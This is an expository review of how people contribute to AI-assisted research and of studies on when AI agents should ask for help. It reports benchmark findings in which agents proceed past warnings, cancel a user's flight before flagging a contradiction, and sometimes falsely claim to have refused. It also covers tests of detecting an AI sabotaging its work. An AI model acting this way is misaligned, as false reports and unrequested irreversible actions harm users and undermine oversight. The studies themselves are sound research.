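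The system started two lines of work, one to prove the claim and one to disprove it. An agent searched by computer for descriptions without the required property and found some. It recognised that this didn't settle the question, because the same group might have another description that had the property. A reviewer agent checking its report noticed a possible way to prove the claim instead, and the first agent switched to that. Another round of review found a flaw in the new proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect.

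Lackenby read it anyway. He saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy" and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. After he explained the correction, the system wrote a complete proof. He then generalised the result and added examples, and a final AI review found two minor issues for him to fix.

The agents had found the proof strategy and the gap in it, and Lackenby filled the gap. He also saw that the rejected proof was worth saving, which may have been the rarer skill. We don't know whether the agents could have filled the gap with more time, because he did it first. He thinks the system "works best when the user is familiar with the area".

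This was expert knowledge, though perhaps not *tacit* knowledge, which people have but have not written down and may find hard to put into words. A textbook might have contained what Lackenby needed. Bérczi's note is a better example of tacit knowledge. It included a hint he had picked up from using AlphaEvolve, another Google AI system, on the same problem. AlphaEvolve had failed on the harder cases but had suggested where a formula might come from. An AI limited to the published literature would probably not have had this hint, much as Robin had no way of telling which test materials one laboratory had available. But once Bérczi had written it down, the agents could use it like any other fact.

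Zheng and colleagues also show an AI asking directly for this kind of help. In the sofa session, a reviewer agent keeps rejecting a program that is too slow, and the coordinator asks the user for "a mathematical intuition for a better pruning strategy", a way to discard hopeless cases early. The user suggests one based on topology, and the work continues. The session is an illustration of the design, so it doesn't show how often real users have such an intuition to offer.

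### Judging whether a result is worth anything

Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, and Mizuno could compare his networks with a table of records. Most research has no such test and depends on judgement instead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody provides that judgement.

The experiment used the main question from each of two AI papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a certain kind of model receives data that differ from what was expected. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 worth of model use, rented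 processors and access to the open web. The researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 ("reject" and "strong reject").

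David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked its examples and seemed to have made its choices after seeing the results. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found no original positive contribution, and both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to see what mattered.

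The agents' schedules help explain the results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on weak tests, and spent most of the remaining time writing up the failure. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They made many small corrections but never started over with a different approach, as Mizuno more than once told ChatGPT to do. This difference is suggestive, but the two projects used different models, and one had a clear test of success, which was whether a network broke the record.

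The agents regularly sent their drafts to a reviewing agent, which raised many of the points that the authors later made and never recommended acceptance. However, it mixed the fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They needed someone to tell them which objection meant starting again. The reviewing agent also never saw a good paper, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised one.

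People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this supplied research judgement, so the experiment shows fairly clearly what happens without it. It doesn't show whether an hour of an expert's time halfway through would have saved either paper.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. The task also required a paper, so an agent had no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But most of the same faults appeared when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, though that agent found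 a realistic dataset. They plan to test newer models, which may well do better.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of an agent's chance of getting at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical obstacles wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

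### Physical work

People do the laboratory work because a language model cannot physically do it. In August 2026 Anthropic published results on protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target and can serve as the basis for drugs. Claude designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic reported the results itself.

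AI now also does some of the interpretation of experiments that people run. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a second test, in which Claude received a contract laboratory's raw files from a chemical analysis and a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned finished results in about 20 minutes and estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The two analyses of Robin's eye-drug experiment agreed much less closely, differing by a factor of four. In both cases people had prepared the samples and run the instruments.

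Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026, where human scientists do all the experiments. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

### Who found the enzymes?

The laboratory's first result also started an argument about who had done what. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a series of short repeated DNA sequences next to one of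 these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, but nobody yet knows what it does.

Anthropic says people gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue. But the instructions had already narrowed the search. Anthropic's scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of this one enzyme type, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They also gave the agents five known examples, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports, and did not publish the exact prompts. The claimed discovery was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Indian Express' *Anthropic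 says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Claude's claimed contribution was to recognise the repeats and an additional protein as parts of a larger system.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years without publishing. He first came across the enzymes in 2022. For about three years the group had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and during that work had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. A year before the announcement, the group had analysed data from an experiment on infected microbes, which helped them find the RNA genes that go with the enzymes. They had shared this with Claude too. Anthropic's agents later used data from the same experiment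 as evidence for the system. The New York Times, which first published the Irish Times article, reviewed messages and figures from Mestre that seemed to confirm that Claude had been extensively involved in his research.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre admits that he has no proof. He told elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that Anthropic might have used his data, but he thinks it more likely that its scientists already knew about the sequences and guided the agents towards them with prepared data. The agents may also have found the system independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. That makes it more plausible that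 a broad search would find them, but also that someone at Anthropic had heard of them.

The human share of the work differs in each version. If the agents found the system independently, people chose the enzyme family and did the experiments, and the AI made the key observation. If Anthropic's scientists guided the agents, the scientists made the key observation and the agents repeated it. If Mestre's data reached the model through training, his group contributed a decisive step to the search without being asked or knowing that it was running.

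Anthropic could test the second explanation by publishing the prompts, the prepared data and the agents' logs. The first is harder to test, because training leaves no record of where a model's knowledge came from. One could repeat the search with a model from before Mestre's group started using Claude, but models from three years ago were probably too weak for the task. A similar dispute arose earlier, after OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous mathematical problem and a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work on it.

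### Keeping a record

Better records would settle some of these arguments. The co-mathematician adds notes in the margins of its reports to show where claims come from. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one note credits a method to the user's suggestion and a number to a published paper. This puts the credit next to the step it belongs to, and would have made Lackenby's correction easy to find. The agents that write the report also write the notes, so someone still has to check the notes.

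Mizuno published every visible prompt and answer from the 52 relevant rounds, including the long unsuccessful stretches, and Kirgis and colleagues documented every human intervention. Readers can therefore disagree with the interpretation. For example, they can see what came before "please devise a new principle" and decide whether that request was the decisive human contribution or a trivial one.

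These records start with the session, so they leave out the years other people spent developing the methods the model learned, and they would not have settled the first of Mestre's suspicions. They also leave out much of the person's own thinking. Lackenby made his most important contribution in his head while reading a rejected proof, and a log of his messages would show only the correction he typed afterwards.

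Selection bias is a bigger problem than missing detail. Zheng and colleagues gave the co-mathematician to a small number of mathematicians and present three cases that went well. They acknowledge that other users found it less effective but don't say how many, or what those users did differently. Mizuno's transcript also records a single success. If a thousand people asked a chatbot to break a mathematical record and only one succeeded, all thousand transcripts might contain the same sensible advice about abandoning weak ideas and looking for new principles.

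## How can an AI tell when it should ask a person?

Lackenby filled the gap in the group-theory proof because he chose to read a proof that the system had marked as incorrect. When a search has thousands of branches, we can't rely on someone choosing to read the right one, so the AI needs a rule for *routing*, which means deciding whether it or a person does a given step.

The simplest rule compares two chances of being right. The AI hands over a step when

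$$p_{\text{person}} - p_{\text{AI}} > \frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

Suppose an expert's answer costs \$500 and a wrong step costs \$10,000. Asking is then worthwhile if the expert is more than 5 percentage points more likely than the AI to get the step right. In the forty-step example, people were right 95% of the time, so the AI should ask about any step it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. It would ask about the three weak steps, where its chance is 60%, and do the other 37 itself, where its chance is 99.5%.

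The difficulty is that the AI has to estimate its own chance of being right. If it puts that chance at 92% for one of the weak steps, it keeps the step, and the project's chance of success falls from about 71% to about 45%. Too little confidence does even more damage here. An AI that put its chance at 85% on every step would hand all forty to people, who would finish the project only 13% of the time.

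The AI's confidence estimates have to differ between strong and weak steps, as well as being calibrated in the ordinary sense. Averaged over all forty steps, the AI is right 96.5% of the time. If it stated 96.5% confidence at every step, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never ask for help. The *Brier score* measures both calibration and how well the estimates separate strong steps from weak ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An AI that always says 96.5% scores 0.033, while one that correctly says 60% on weak steps and 99.5% on strong ones scores 0.023.

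The rule also requires an estimate of how likely the person is to be right, but an AI rarely has a record of how well a particular expert answers a particular kind of question. In many experiments that combine people and AI, this estimate is left out, and only the AI's confidence determines which questions go to a person.

### Noticing that something is missing

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026 by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice that they need to ask. It uses 300 tasks from existing benchmarks. Half require changing real software, and half require writing SQL database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the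 Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

The annotators rejected any gap in the task's information that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default. They kept a task only if reference models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it once it had the missing information.

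Agents send questions to a simulated human, a language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Vague questions get no answer, and one question can fill at most one gap.

Two numbers describe how well an agent asks. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of its questions that target a gap, and *recall*, $R$, is the share of the gaps that its questions fill. Trinh and colleagues combine them into a score called Ask-F1:

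$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Asking about everything therefore leads to a low score.

In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL, Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software, Ask-F1 |
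|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives slightly different ones: 38% for SQL and 12% for software when the best model has to ask, and 64–88% for software with full information. The appendix leaderboard matches the table on the two results where the model has to ask. It also includes a later model, GPT-5.5, which passed 32% of the software tasks, a large improvement, and 27% of the SQL tasks. Newer models have appeared since.

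The drop from about 90% to 39% partly reflects strict scoring, since an agent passes only if it fills every gap in the task. Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the SQL gaps. If it had that chance at each gap independently, it would fill all four gaps of a typical task in only $0.61^4 \approx 14\%$ of attempts. Agents are therefore better at noticing gaps than their pass rates suggest, though a search with many steps would also fail if the agent missed a single gap.

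Most of the gaps in the SQL tasks became visible only after the work had started, so asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only a task's description and could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

### Different ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, and most of their reasoning failures came from confidently applying a false belief. In one run, GPT-5.4 relied on a database column for economic resilience, although it had been told in its instructions that no such column existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only 36% targeted a gap.

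Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this for 45% of its "alignment" failures on SQL, the runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is 9 of 20 such runs, all from the condition in which it had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20. The distinction between noticing a problem and acting on it is interesting, but 20 runs are weak evidence for what Trinh and colleagues call a stable fingerprint of the model.

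They also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it gained up to one more point in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and pass rate all improved on tasks the model had not seen. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model probably learned something more general than which facts SQL tasks tend to omit. However, each test set had only 30 tasks.

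The rewards imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ points and a useless one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected score whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. That threshold is reasonable if a colleague can answer in ten seconds. A laboratory whose expert needs a day to answer would want a much higher one, and would have to train with different rewards to get it.

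HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice that they lack information, not whether they notice that they lack ability. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that models could do when they had all the facts, whereas the AI does the weak steps in the forty-step example badly even with all the facts. An agent can notice that nobody has told it what counts as a quick pit stop, but there is no similar gap to notice when its judgement is poor. The simulated human is also easier to work with than a real one, because it answers at once, never gets tired and has an exact answer for every gap.

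### Doubting its own work

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies the case where an AI lacks the ability to do a task. As a small language model writes an answer, an estimator updates $B_t$, the probability that the finished answer will be right, after each token. Its evidence includes how evenly the model spread probability over the possible next tokens. If $B_t$ gets too low, the small model stops and a larger model takes over with the small model's notes. The helper is another AI, but the decision is the same as for a handover to a person.

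In the simplest version of the method, the small model hands over when

$$B_t < q - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}} + \frac{c_{\text{rest}}}{c_{\text{error}}},$$

where $q$ is the helper's chance of being right, $c_{\text{ask}}$ and $c_{\text{error}}$ are the costs of asking and of an error, and $c_{\text{rest}}$ is what finishing the answer would cost. This is the earlier rule with one more consideration, that stopping now saves the rest of the work.

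The formula leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation, Shaikh gave the helper a 90% chance of being right and set the penalty for asking at 15% of the penalty for an error. The formula handed over 62% of the tasks after a single token, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Shaikh then calculated the best policy by working backwards from the last token. This policy waited much longer. Early on, it handed over a task only when $B_t$ was below a few per cent, and it raised the threshold to 75% at the end. It handed over 40% of the tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were right.

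In the simulation, waiting for one more token counted only one five-hundredth as much as an error and did no lasting harm. But in the Minecraft experiment, an agent that waited for more than three failures before asking often got stuck beyond rescue. A good rule for when to ask therefore has to consider the lasting harm a delay might do.

Shaikh also simulated an AI that is confidently wrong, by making some of the tasks it would fail look like ones it would get right. As the share of disguised failures rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, so the AI asked for less help although it needed just as much. Shaikh proves that with the simple formula, the extra cost of using an estimate $\hat{B}_t$ instead of the true $B_t$ is at most

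$$c_{\text{error}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|B_t - \hat{B}_t|.$$

For example, if the estimate is off by 10 percentage points on average, the extra loss per task is at most a tenth of the loss from an error. Shaikh concludes that improving the estimate helps more than using a more sophisticated decision rule.

Shaikh designed the simulated data to fit the theory, so these results are not evidence about real language models. The test on real models was much smaller. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 257 short programming problems. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. An estimator trained on the small model's successes and failures was informative but far from reliable. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked them correctly 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Between about a quarter and half of the way through the answers, confidence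 was briefly at least as high for wrong ones as for right ones.

With a fixed threshold, the small model handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Shaikh reports that this took no more computation than the small model alone, because bad attempts were abandoned early. But Shaikh measured computation in tokens, and a token from the larger model takes more computation to produce. The test also didn't use the policy that did best in the simulation.

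The large model solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the small model failed. Problems that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and the same may well be true of an AI and a human expert who learned from the same literature. If so, an AI that assumes the expert has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly would ask too often about the hardest steps.

Using the method to decide when to call a person would also require training data. Shaikh could get this data by running each program and checking whether it passed its tests. A research group would need many steps whose outcomes it already knows, and those are likely to be routine. The estimator might therefore be least reliable on unusual steps, where the AI has most reason to ask.

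### Acting first and asking later

Even an AI that notices a problem can notice it too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user wants. The other task differs in a single detail that makes this wrong or impossible, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%.

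Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest, in a statistical tie. Across all 17 models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and held back in 59.1% of the cases where they should not have. Skill at the task did not help models hold back, and a model that completed the version where it should act was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the version where it should not.

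Models spotted some problems much more easily than others, getting 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a tool it needed but only 28% when it found conflicting evidence. Liu and colleagues class missing and broken tools as limits on capability, and find them easier to recognise than gaps in information. This finding may not extend to a lack of skill, because an agent can see that a tool is absent or returns an error, but a lack of skill produces no error message.

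The agents were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. Of the tasks they should have declined, they declined about 63% of those that involved such an action and 62% of those that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they went ahead and then claimed to have refused.

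In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received a tool result that revealed the problem and had continued anyway.

Language models generated the tasks, and another model judged the agents' replies, which could introduce errors. But three human reviewers each approved at least 94 of a sample of 100 pairs. The benchmark counts both refusing and asking as success, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have asked a useful question.

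### Learning when mistakes are permanent

The cancelled flight shows a weakness in the usual machine learning approach of trying things and learning from the results. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to a single choice between two actions, which they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

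An agent that never tries either action makes no progress, and one that tries the wrong action can't try again. The agent can't learn from experience which action is right, because it learns nothing until it has made the only decision that matters. Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody regularly returns it to the start.

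Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a *mentor*, a person it can ask what to do. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees the current state $s_t$ and decides whether to ask. If it asks, the mentor shows it the action they would take in that state, $\pi^m(s_t)$. The agent then chooses its own action $a_t$, which affects the next state.

They measure success by *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent can expect to collect than the mentor would have collected from the same starting point:

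$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one step, between 0 and 1, and $s_t^m$ is the state the mentor would have reached by then. The mentor and the agent follow separate paths, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, almost the maximum. Some other definitions of regret compare the two only from the agent's current state. By those definitions, an agent incurs no regret while in Hell, because no action there is better than any other.

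The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks should both grow more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. Its average loss per step and the share of steps at which it asks then both approach zero. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since the agent could always ask to avoid regret or never ask to avoid questions.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions, an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Avoiding both outcomes therefore also requires the mentor's way of choosing actions to belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples.

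The agent also has to be able to apply advice from one situation to a similar one. This assumption is called *local generalisation*. Write $\mu_t(s,a)$ for the chance of avoiding an irreparable error at step $t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. There must be some constant $L$ such that for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

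The left side is the difference in the chance of avoiding disaster between taking the mentor's advice for this state and taking their advice for another. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two states. Suppose a medical AI has asked a doctor about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and now sees one of 3.1 mm. If $L$ were 0.2 per millimetre, reusing the advice would change the chance of avoiding disaster by at most 2 percentage points.

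The agent can then work as follows.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor, does what they would do and stores the new example.
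4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Occasionally it asks anyway, at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind meets both goals. If $n$ numbers describe each state, then its regret and its number of questions both grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The exponent is always below 1, so both become negligible compared with $T$ as $T$ grows. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that can make permanent mistakes, faces infinitely many possible states, and never gets to start again.

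The agent's extra risk of an irreparable error, compared with the mentor's, shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The agent can lose at most the reward from all $T$ steps to such an error, so multiplying this extra risk by $T$ gives the exponent in the regret bound above.

But "eventually" can be a very long time, as the numbers for $n=1$ and $n=10$ show. They leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

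| | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| Bound on questions in a million steps | about 32,000 (3%) | about 530,000 (53%) |
| Steps until the bound falls to 1% of them | $10^8$ | $10^{44}$ |

When each state is described by one number, the agent is fairly independent after a million steps. With ten numbers, the upper bound on its questions is still half of those steps, because the agent needs an earlier example near every state it may meet. Halving the distance between examples takes twice as many examples along a line, but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many in ten dimensions. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a stock of existing examples could improve the bounds a lot.

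### What the mentor must be able to do

In this theory the mentor can make mistakes, and the agent's performance then approaches that of an imperfect mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) has a stronger result for a more limited setting, in which the agent sometimes delegates an action to an adviser. According to Plaut and colleagues, the adviser must take only safe actions and have some chance, however small, of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible performance even if the adviser's own is mediocre.

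Kosoy's adviser must reliably know what not to do, but may be quite bad at choosing among the safe options. That seems closer to what a human expert could offer a superhuman system. An experienced chemist may know which reactions would cause an explosion without knowing which would give the best yield. But never making an unsafe choice is a lot to ask of an expert, and the guarantee doesn't cover a best action that no person would ever take. The proof also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the world. With finitely many states, the agent can eventually ask about each one and never needs to judge whether two situations are similar.

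Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also combines a mentor with Bayesian inference, in which the agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the world and updates it as evidence arrives. Plaut and colleagues place it among works that focus on safety, or that judge reward only from the agent's current situation onward. A guarantee of the second kind compares the agent's next actions with the mentor's, but doesn't account for whether the mentor would have avoided that situation.

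### How far the theory reaches

Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor. In the forty-step example, people working alone do slightly worse than the AI alone, so matching the mentor on the whole project would be worse than having no mentor. Their agent also cannot discover anything better than what the mentor does, because it never observes its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers.

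Applying the theory only to the steps that people do better, where the goal is to match them, would require the AI to know which steps those are. That is the same problem the routing rule was meant to solve.

The proof also assumes that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations without error by calculating their exact distance from its earlier examples. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect detection is a major open problem. The distance must reflect differences that matter to the decision. If the risk of cancer rose sharply at 3 mm, spots of 2.9 and 3.1 mm would be almost the same size but carry very different risks. An agent that misreads the units in a data file has the same problem, because the file looks just like the last one. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often continued despite a visible warning, and the theory does not cover an agent that notices a problem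 and goes ahead.

Asking a person whenever something is unfamiliar may work particularly badly in research. A surgical robot's thousandth operation may resemble some of its earlier ones, but a search for new results is supposed to reach states that nobody has seen before, so an agent that followed this rule might never become independent.

Unfamiliar states are a problem for the mentor too. In the theory, the mentor has an action for every state the agent could reach. But a mathematician who joins a proof after the AI has introduced 200 definitions of its own may not know what to do next.

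## Does adding people give better results than the AI alone?

The forty-step example assumed that experts are right 95% of the time at steps where the AI is right only 60% of the time. Experiments can show whether people have such an advantage, and whether a process that combines them with the AI uses it. Most experiments use separate questions with known answers, because those are much easier to score than a long research project.

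### The most that people can add

*Complementarity* means that people and AI together do better than either alone. Many studies test only whether a person does better with an AI than without one, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls augmentation. This is a weaker test, because someone can improve a lot with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone.

Suppose a combined system answers each question with either the AI's answer or the people's. A handover then changes the result only if exactly one of them is right. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $h$ the share of questions that only the people get right, and $m$ the share that only the AI gets right. If routing sends a fraction $r_h$ of the people's questions and a fraction $r_m$ of the AI's questions to people, then

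$$\text{combined accuracy} = a + h\,r_h - m\,r_m.$$

Perfect routing would give people every question that only they get right and none that only the AI gets right, so the ceiling is $a + h$. This ceiling applies only to choosing between finished answers. People and AI can exceed it by building on each other's work. For example, when Lackenby repaired the group-theory proof, there was no complete proof to choose.

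### A test on nine kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured this ceiling in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered reading comprehension, graduate-level science, puzzles, facts, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user, among other tasks. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer as its final one.

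The human answers came from 420 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They had experience rating AI output but were not experts in the subjects. Three to five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so the label "people alone" is only roughly accurate.

Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions because the AI already answered 98% of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set the routing rules, then tested the combinations on the other 952.

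| Who was right | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% |

The AI alone scored 68.9% and the people scored 49.9%. Perfect routing would have scored 77.8%, but the best actual combination scored 69.3%, which is four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone.

For every question that only the people got right, there were about three that only the AI got right, so handing over questions at random would have lowered the score. The routing rules used the AI's confidence, sometimes together with the people's, and sent people only 9 of the 85 questions that only they got right. Since the net gain was four questions, the routing must also have handed over about five that only the AI got right.

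The AI was only a little less confident when it needed help. Its average confidence was 70% on the 76 useful questions it kept, compared with 77% on the questions only it got right. Xu and colleagues also tried every possible confidence threshold on the test questions themselves, which gives the method an unfair advantage, and still got no more than 69.5%.

On the deception conversations, confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so it was no help. One set asked whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its assigned work. The AI judged 58% of these cases correctly and people judged 42% correctly, but perfect routing between them would have reached 80%. People caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught small departures from instructions in the middle of routine work.

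A gain of four questions could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only 5.4% of the time, which is barely above the usual false-positive rate. They tested one model, and they acknowledge that experts might do much better than lay participants, particularly on the science questions.

### Showing people the AI's answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people with 191 questions on which the AI had low confidence. They reported results for 122 and used the rest for calibration.

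In one condition, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller rise may be due to chance.

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Xu and colleagues infer it from participants adopting an AI suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI's own answer was wrong. But these participants still did slightly better on such questions than people who had no help, so it is hard to say that the suggestions made their judgement worse. A more modest reading is that participants mostly learned what the AI already knew, which is useful to them but adds little to a system that already includes the AI.

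### Splitting the questions

The other condition, *subtask delegation*, is closer to a hybrid process.

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, nearly nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence.
3. It flags every subtask on which its confidence is below 80%, about one in five overall.
4. A participant sees the whole list, has to answer the flagged subtasks and may correct the others.
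5. GPT-5-mini combines everything into a final answer.

According to the description of the interface, the participants also saw the AI's proposed answers. But elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues say the participants did not see them, and give this as a reason why delegation caused less overreliance.

The results varied enormously between types of question.

| Low-confidence questions | Number | People alone | AI alone | Subtask delegation |
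|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| FACTS Search (linked facts) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
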